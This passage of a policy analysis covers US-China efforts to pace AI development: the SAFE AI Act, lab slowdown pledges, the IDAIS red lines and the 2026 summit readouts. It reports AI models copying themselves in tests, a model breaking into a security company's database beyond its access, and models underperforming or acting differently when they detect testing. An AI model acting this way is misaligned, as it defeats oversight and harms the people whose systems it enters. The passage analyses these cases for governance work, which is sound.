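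The bill's pacing provision is its most important for mutual restraint. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit the inputs they use to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. No earlier federal bill dealt with pacing directly.

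The SAFE AI Act would give a president something to offer China in negotiations, although its limits would not depend on what China does. The United States now has no law written to carry out a negotiator's promise to slow the growth of AI capabilities. The June withdrawal shows that officials can improvise with export controls, but companies could challenge an improvised cap in court, and a Chinese negotiator might reasonably doubt that it would last.

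Two other bills would leave more of the testing to independent organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. In September, by contrast, Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block unsafe models with a clause overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

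The SAFE AI Act would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and with one Republican sponsor it is far from having those votes. Time is also an obstacle, because most of the Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If it became law in January 2027, it would take full effect around July 2028, about six months before Trump leaves office. His successor might be more supportive, since a poll for the AI newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

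### The companies ask for a slower pace

In June 2026, before the summer's break-ins became public, Anthropic called for "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. The mechanism would be loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading labs would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

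Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, in which he wanted companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. By Axios's count, the four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

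Anthropic's lobbying did not match the essay. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft.

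On 30 November Amodei outlined a stronger proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

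Unlike the 2023 pause letter, this promise comes from someone who can keep it, because Amodei controls when Anthropic trains a model. He gave a date, and outside evaluators with employee-like access could in principle confirm that he kept to it. Six weeks is also a significant loss of time for a company competing with OpenAI and Google.

The effect on the wider risk is small, however. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. The figure is probably so low because other companies' work and Anthropic's own smaller experiments continue. If it is roughly right, a slowdown has to cover every leading lab to delay dangerous capabilities substantially, and only governments can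 arrange that.

### "China will not stop"

The most common American argument against slowing down is about China. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. It would be very bad for the United States if China had the most capable AI.
2. China will develop AI as fast as it can whatever the United States does.
3. China is close enough behind that an American slowdown would put it in front.
4. Therefore the United States should not slow down.

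Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That reason is weaker if nobody can control a superintelligence, because it would then matter much less which country built it. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise, so someone who shares his values but is more pessimistic about controlling AI could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion about a pause.

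Whether China would overtake America depends on how much America slows down and for how long. Suppose the lead is seven months, the average that Epoch AI found. If American developers worked at three quarters of their normal speed for a year, they would make nine months of progress while China made twelve, and the lead would shrink to four months. At half speed it would shrink to one month, and a complete halt would eliminate it in seven months. On these numbers, the argument that China would overtake is strong against a long unilateral pause and fairly weak against a mild slowdown.

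This arithmetic also leaves out distillation. Chinese companies distill American models, so a US slowdown would slow China too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that Chinese companies would have worse American algorithms to steal. If the two effects together cut China's speed by a quarter, a year at half speed would leave the United States four months ahead instead of one, but nobody knows the true fraction. A defender of the original argument can also reply that once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could be worth far more than it is today, so even mild pacing would be risky.

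The premise that China will race regardless has the least evidence behind it. Chinese officials have offered no limit and Beijing is spending heavily on chips, but the United States has been racing too, so this is weak evidence of how China would answer a serious offer to slow down together. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would refuse any pacing deal that kept it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. If he is right, whether China races depends partly on what Washington offers and threatens, contrary to the premise.

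Salib's point is awkward for Amodei, who wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls make an American slowdown less risky by making it harder for China to catch up in the meantime. For the same reason, they make a joint slowdown look to Beijing like agreeing to stay behind.

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the United States should not slow down alone. If both countries slowed at the same rate, the American lead would stay about where it was. The remaining danger is that China would agree to a limit and secretly break it. How serious that danger is depends on how well inspectors could detect cheating.

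## The red lines proposed by Chinese and Western scientists

Inspectors can catch a state cheating only if the two governments have agreed on what counts as cheating. Neither government has published a definition of an AI system that is too dangerous to build. The closest comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have tried since 2023 to write down what no AI system should do. Their best-known text lists five red lines. If the lines are read literally, current models have probably crossed one or two of them, and another is worded too loosely for anyone to tell whether a model has crossed it.

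The meetings are track-two dialogue, so the participants cannot commit their governments. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in a separate dialogue with Chinese experts, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments find this useful because they keep "total deniability" over whatever the participants come up with. Officials also have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies. Scholars do, so they can try out wording, notice where the two sides mean different things by the same word, and give officials a draft. But scholars cannot order a company to stop training, admit inspectors to a data centre or offer chips in exchange for a limit, and they may not know what their own government would accept.

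### Five meetings

Four scientists convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of whom held posts in China. The signatories asked governments to register powerful models and monitor large data centres. They also wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, but they did not name any red lines.

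The participants supplied the names in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

1. be able to copy or improve itself, or build a system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help;
2. act to "unduly increase its power and influence";
3. substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
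4. be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The signers put the burden of proof on developers. They also suggested that countries should lose access to global markets if their AI rules failed an international audit. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed for the first time. So did Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance.

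In Venice that September, the scientists added a stage before a model reaches a red line. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, and a developer whose model passed one would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) includes the option of requiring independent experts to approve that case before any further training, which would in effect pause training until they did. The scientists also asked for research into ways for one state to check another's claims. The signers included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first employee of a leading American AI company to sign.

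The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception. The signers wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and checks, according to the organisers' account in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

In London in April 2026, the scientists shifted their focus from AI systems escaping their developers' control to people misusing them. They predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. The full text of their statement, which Tsinghua published in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), assigns the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. It contains no red lines, but the signers wanted governments and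 developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to make this a legal obligation. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models.

London was a retreat from the earlier aim of forbidding abilities altogether, but it may also have suited the two governments better, because neither wants a criminal gang to be able to shut down a power grid, even though they disagree about which of them should lead in AI.

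Several of the Chinese signatories are close to their government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. So did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance and advises the State Council. The Shanghai list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also includes Wei Kai, who runs the AI institute of a think tank under China's industry ministry. Yao holds no government post, but in June 2024 Xi sent him a letter praising his work. The American signatories are mostly academics and have no comparable connection to the Trump administration.

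### Would anyone know if a model crossed a line?

Researchers can test for self-copying by putting a model on an isolated computer and asking it to start a working copy of itself. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had done this in at least half of their trials. They announced in the paper's title that AI had surpassed the self-replicating red line, and Pan signed the Shanghai statement seven months later. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves, and the weights were already on the machine. A model escaping from a company would also have to get its weights off a guarded server and find chips to run on. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested such steps separately in 2025, models could do many of them but not all. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the review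 that Bengio chairs, says current systems are improving but still fall short of what a full loss of control would require.

The self-improvement part of the first red line is harder to apply. Companies already use models to write code and run experiments for the next model, with people directing the work. As models take over more of this work, people's involvement will at some point fall short of what the signers meant by help, but no test identifies that point. A company could claim to comply by having a manager approve every step without understanding it.

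The line on power seeking fails the second of the four questions for judging a promise, whether an outsider could tell if someone had broken it. The answer depends on how one interprets the word "unduly". When Claude Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database during a test, it gained access that nobody had given it, but only to pursue its assigned task. Two governments could argue indefinitely about whether that crossed the line. The line also forbids an action rather than an ability, so a regulator could show a violation only after the model had acted.

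Testers have better methods for weapons, since they can compare how well untrained people do with and without a model's help. The London signers wrote that in two years frontier models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on written questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial of practical work with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models in that trial are now well over a year old. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added stricter safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Whether a model has crossed this line therefore depends on how much help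 counts as substantial, and on whether testers judge it with its safeguards on or off. For an open-weight model, they should assume the safeguards are off.

The evidence that models have crossed a line is strongest for cyberattacks. The best American models get through most of a simulated attack on a company network, and during the summer several models broke into real ones. Anthropic had already reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets, with the model doing most of the work. According to a measure cited by the Paris Peace Forum (2026), the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without human help was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026, compared with an estimate of eight months in late 2025. The faster rate means almost sixfold growth in a year, rather than nearly threefold. The Beijing signers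 did not define a "serious" loss, so one could still argue that no model has crossed the line, but few security experts would want to rely on that argument.

Deception is the most troublesome red line because a model that crosses it will tend to pass the tests for it. Testers have already caught models deliberately performing worse, or behaving differently, when they detect a test. Bengio's review, as reported in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, warns that testing before release is getting harder because models can increasingly detect when they are being studied. A model crosses the Beijing line only if it misleads people "consistently". Nobody has shown that a current model can do this, but a model that could would also be misleading the researchers trying to show it.

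A treaty based on the Beijing list could require companies to withdraw existing models, a problem the list's drafters did not face in 2024. If both states banned autonomous cyberattack ability at today's level, American companies would have to withdraw their best models. Chinese companies would have weaker models to withdraw, but they could not recall any open-weight model that crossed the line. Governments would more likely set the limit above what current models can do, and they would need to replace the list's sentence on cyberattacks with a threshold.

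### A Chinese attempt at thresholds

The most developed Chinese attempt to define such thresholds is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Staff from both organisations are among the Dialogues' signatories. For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line, as an early warning, and a red line. Developers can release a model normally if it is below the yellow line. Between the lines, they need stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model. Above the red line, they should suspend development or deployment.

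Assessors decide where a model belongs by considering the setting in which people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and whether the model has the ability to enable that harm. This is more useful than a test score alone because the same hacking skill is more dangerous in an open-weight model than in one that only vetted defenders can use. But it also gives a government more room to dispute the result, since assessors must use their own judgment about the setting and the threat.

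The laboratory then tested a range of American and Chinese models and found that none had crossed a red line. No model had reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks or for doing AI research beyond human control. Some reasoning models had reached the yellow line for self-copying or deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had reached it for biological and chemical risks. The tests covered versions of four of the five Beijing red lines, but the laboratory did not test separately for power seeking.

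These results were soon out of date. Nine months later, the scientists in London called AI-enabled cyberattacks an imminent threat. A threshold in an agreement would therefore need frequent new tests, and the two states would have to accept each other's results or run the tests together.

The framework is voluntary, and Chinese regulators have not made its red lines a condition for registering a model. Signatures currently oblige the signers to do little. For example, Z.ai's chief executive signed the Beijing statement, which called for governments to have ways to stop the distribution of dangerous models. In June 2026 the company published the weights of GLM-5.2. This broke no promise, because nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 crosses a red line. But if a later model does, publishing its weights would take away the means of control that the signers asked for.

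### Other channels

The longest-running dialogue on the subject is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has held 14 rounds since October 2019. The participants concentrate on national security and have spent much of their effort on vocabulary. They published a shared glossary in August 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and then both defined nine of them, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025). Nine terms is a modest output, but a treaty could fail at the first dispute if the two sides meant different things by "loss of control". Dong Ting, one of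 the Tsinghua participants, told China Daily that the point was to learn why the two sides define terms differently.

The Tsinghua participants ask for much less than the IDAIS signatories. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, suggests more expert talks, better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. Sun Chenghao, a fellow there, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Neither proposes limiting what a civilian model can do. Since these scholars work closest to Chinese diplomacy, their positions are probably a better guide than the Beijing red lines to what the Chinese government would discuss now.

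American researchers have also travelled to China on their own. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip in spring 2026 on which they made "the American case" about loss of control. They returned convinced that there was a basis for structured talks.

Two open statements in the autumn of 2025 asked for more than any of these dialogues. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among the signatories. A follow-up conference looked for measurable thresholds, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers topics from loss of control and hacking to children's safety and human rights. This breadth may attract more supporters in the UN, but it would make an agreement between Washington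 and Beijing harder, since China is unlikely to accept foreign rules about human rights in exchange for a rule about AI systems that copy themselves. As of December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement the signatories wanted.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, comes closest to calling for a pause. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of China's best-known computer scientists. The ban is a stronger limit than either government has discussed. The Chinese government has neither adopted their position nor visibly punished them for it.

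### What governments picked up

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers do not name the officials and have an obvious interest in reporting a warm reception. Officials can also express enthusiasm in private without committing to anything.

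Of the scientists' requests, the call for an incident channel most closely matches what governments did later. The Venice signers asked states to agree on incident reporting in September 2024, and Xiao asked for better communication about incidents shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four months after that visit, the two governments agreed on a direct line. But Bessent says the United States proposed it, and governments have had hotlines since the 1960s, so American officials probably did not need the scientists to suggest one.

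Other official positions also match the scientists' statements. The Venice signers wanted states to recognise each other's safety frameworks, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 includes shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. TC260's first framework, which warned of AI that copies itself and seeks control, appeared six months after the Beijing statement. Its third framework lists the kinds of deception that worried the scientists in Shanghai. Bessent said the official AI talks aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China US launch AI dialogue*. The London signers had raised the same concern a month earlier. The 2024 pledge to keep nuclear decisions under human control came after five years of Brookings–Tsinghua talks about military AI, though Washington had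 already adopted the same principle for itself in 2022.

The scientists and the officials read the same research and saw the same incidents, so similar wording doesn't prove that one group influenced the other. The case for influence is stronger in China, where some people belong to both groups. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members include the Shanghai institute that Yao heads. China's leadership may still not share the scientists' fear of misaligned AI. However, Rebecca Arcesati notes in DigiChina that Xi distinguished in July between "inherent and secondary risks", which could suggest concern about flaws in the models themselves.

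*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute deeply pessimistic about controlling superintelligence, is more hopeful. It collects statements by Chinese leaders and prominent scientists as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The two groups should be counted separately, because the scientists have asked for bans on certain abilities, while the leaders have asked for monitoring, emergency plans and global governance.

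So far, governments have mostly taken up the least demanding measures: warnings, talks about testing and principles for nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the Beijing statement's registration threshold for training runs or the Venice requirement for approval before further training. The UN seems unlikely to fill the gap. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before the UN's 2026 meeting on AI, governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

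### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters of the Dialogues often compare them to the Pugwash conferences, as does Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The conferences first brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Their strongest claim to have changed a superpower's policy concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

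In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing missiles to shoot down other missiles. Some American scientists came to think that these defences would make everyone less safe, because if one side built them, the other would build more missiles to get through, leaving both sides poorer and more heavily armed. Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical, and as late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed American officials' proposal to limit defences. Five years later, his government signed a treaty that allowed each side only two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

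The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists who had met the argument at such conferences helped to persuade their leaders. The order of events is consistent with this, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Their system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly. The US Senate had approved an American system in 1969 by a single vote, which gave Moscow a reason to trade away its own before the American one grew. New multiple-warhead missiles were also making defences easier to overwhelm. Pugwash is fairly good evidence that scientists can carry an unfamiliar argument to a rival government, but weak evidence that they can bring about a treaty its leaders would not otherwise have wanted.

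The argument that won in 1972 appealed to self-interest. Each superpower came to believe that its own missile defences would not protect it. The equivalent for AI would be for both governments to believe that a superintelligence would escape its builder's control, which would make winning the race worth very little. Scientists at the Dialogues have been making that argument since the Ditchley Park meeting, and the test incidents of 2026 may have strengthened it more than any statement did. The missile argument took eight years to go from a conference paper to a treaty, but the scientists in London expected serious damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks within a year.

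James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is the right model for now. He told a Brookings panel in October that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He would start with standards and guidelines. His point about data is a good one, because there is no agreed way to measure power seeking, whereas missile negotiators could count launchers and radars.

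### Self-selected and unable to bind anyone

The statements are not evidence of what Chinese experts in general think, though they are commonly used that way, because people who attend a conference on catastrophic AI risk already believe in that risk. Gao Wen, who also advises the government, opposes restricting AI, and no good survey shows whether he or Yao has more support. The signatories also cannot bind a state, and most of them have no frontier model to give up.

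Sceptics have a weaker case against the claim that Beijing permits this discussion. Senior Chinese academics, a former vice foreign minister and staff of a ministry think tank would probably not have kept signing joint texts with Americans year after year, sometimes in Beijing or Shanghai, if the leadership objected. But permission is far short of agreement. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the October panel that an official dialogue with a "green light from the top in China" matters a great deal, which track-two talks cannot provide.

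## What the two governments have agreed at their summits

Since 2024, American and Chinese leaders have made two modest commitments on AI that appear in both governments' accounts. In November 2024 they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Nothing either government has published about these meetings mentions a limit on how capable a civilian AI system may be.

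| Date | Text | Form of restraint | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Separate statements by each government | None | A date for a second round |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | The same sentence in both readouts | Limit on use: people control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Other military uses; any way to check |
| 30 October 2025, Busan | Trade truce | None | Any agreement on AI |
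| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | Statements that the governments will hold an AI dialogue | None | Date and agenda |
| 20 September 2026, New York | American proposal, described to reporters | Warnings, proposed | China's answer; chip controls |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Two parallel lists of outcomes | Warnings, agreed in principle | What counts as an incident; who staffs the channel; what follows a warning |
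| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Chinese readout; Bessent's account on television | None in the Chinese readout; a limit on military use according to Bessent | The dialogue and the channel |

### From Geneva to Busan

The official talks date from November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and, according to Fudan University, agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Officials held those discussions in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement.

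The sentence on nuclear weapons came six months later, in Lima. Both governments published it, which confirms that they agreed to it. It took Biden's officials some effort to secure, because China had suspended arms-control talks that July over American weapons sales to Taiwan. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with producing a later agreement, presumably this one.

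The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still analyze radar and satellite data and warn a president of incoming missiles. The president would then have a few minutes to decide how to respond, using evidence that nobody had time to check, and neither country would have broken the agreement. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see where AI's role ends. Biden and Xi also said that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but this does not rule out any specific system or use.

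Direct talks on AI safety then stopped. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Xi named AI, telephone fraud and infectious diseases among the areas where the two countries might cooperate, but the leaders announced no agreement on AI.

### An American proposal and a quick answer

Accounts differ on whether AI came up when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Guardian preview of the September summit, *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026), called it "surprisingly absent" from the May talks. Officials on both sides said otherwise at the time. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had discussed AI and agreed to hold talks between their governments. Bessent called the coming talks one of the visit's three most important achievements. The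 Guardian may have meant that the leaders had nothing concrete to announce, which is fair.

The two officials described the purpose of the talks differently. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected a broader agenda than in 2024, perhaps including AI's effect on young people's jobs.

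Bessent made his concrete proposal on 20 September, in talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted each government to tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not part of the discussion. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad". Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the official description, "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", and did not mention Bessent's proposal.

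China accepted the incident channel within a week, which is fast for two governments that had not talked about AI safety for most of the previous two years. Beijing has complained about chip controls in nearly every text on AI since 2023, yet it accepted the channel without any concession on them. So China does not insist on chip concessions in return for every agreement on AI. This is weak evidence about stronger limits, though, because a warning system requires China to give up almost nothing.

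### How to compare two readouts

Each government writes its own readout of a summit and chooses what to leave out, so a commitment is better established when it appears in both. The wording also matters, because "the two sides agreed" records an agreement, while "Xi said the two countries should" records what Xi wants. Readers often miss this difference, as do some news reports.

Both governments published lists of outcomes from the September visit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI one after the other. According to the White House, the countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents". The State Council's version has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI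 incidents". The passages are otherwise nearly identical, and both have the two countries as their subject. The two governments did agree to establish a channel, but neither announced that one was working.

Neither government gave AI much prominence. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh, after drug enforcement and before two pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

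The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's list includes no such agreement, which bears on how reliable the American account is. In Washington, Xi said people must keep "the development of AI" under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Two months later, in the Chinese-language readout of the Shenzhen meeting by 杨 and 王, Xi still uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The Chinese for "super intelligence" appears once in that readout, in a list of areas where Trump wanted more cooperation, after farm products and energy.

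China's drafters adopt American wording when they accept it. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, the Chinese list included the same phrase, with "respect" added in front. The drafters did not adopt "super intelligence", so Xi probably just let Trump use the term he liked.

The ambiguity does little harm to a hotline, but an agreement with real limits would have to define which systems it covers. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than people at nearly everything, which does not exist yet, while "AI" includes even spam filters. A company could argue that a rule about superintelligence did not apply to any of its models.

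Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' readouts of the May visit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both claimed to have agreed on strategic stability, but the Americans presented it as a set of deals and the Chinese as a doctrine. Such ambiguity lets two rivals leave a summit on good terms, but it also lets each later accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other never thought it had made.

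### What came out of Shenzhen

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. If true, this would be the first joint step beyond warnings for civilian AI. The official record does not support the report. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the only sentence on AI is an appeal by Xi for coordination and human control. The same readout records that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. If they had also agreed on guardrails, Beijing could easily have said so there.

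There is even less to check on the American side, where the White House seems to have published no list of outcomes for Shenzhen like the one for Washington. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) did promote a Fox News interview in which Trump talked about superintelligence. BigGo Finance itself reports Trump as saying that he and Xi shared a strong interest in superintelligence but did not get into a specific definition. It is hard to see how they could have set even minimum guardrails without defining the technology.

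Bessent's claim deserves more weight, because he is a cabinet member who had just come back from the meeting. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. But in a sentence quoted by AsiaOne, he described the agreement in two ways that don't match, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the second would cover little more than the decision to start a war or a large attack, which no general staff is known to want to hand to a machine. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima sentence, since a person who presses a button when the computer recommends it is involved.

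Neither version appears in the Chinese readouts or in the declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued the same day, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, so the declaration was an obvious place to restate that people control nuclear decisions. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals.

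Readouts can omit parts of a conversation, so Bessent may well have given an honest account of something Trump proposed and Xi did not dispute. Xi has said for years that people should stay in control of AI, so he would have had no reason to object. But both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI at an international conference in Spain in February 2026, which suggests neither is eager to put such promises in writing. Until Beijing confirms the military pledge, it is best treated as an American report of a friendly exchange.

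### What nobody knows about the incident channel

The channel is the most practical result of the year's diplomacy, but the governments have published very little about how it will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists the details still missing in mid-November: who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, and what either government should do after an alert.

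Bessent proposed warnings for incidents that bear on national security, but the September lists refer only to "incidents", a term broad enough to cover all of the summer's break-ins. When Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's database during a test, no state was the victim. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June, during an internal exercise, but Australia needed that warning more than China did. The clearest case for using the channel would be an accidental intrusion by an American model into a Chinese power company, or the reverse. Without notice, the victim would see an intrusion from its main rival and might well respond to it as an attack. Christopher LaRoche made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and EconoTimes cites it.

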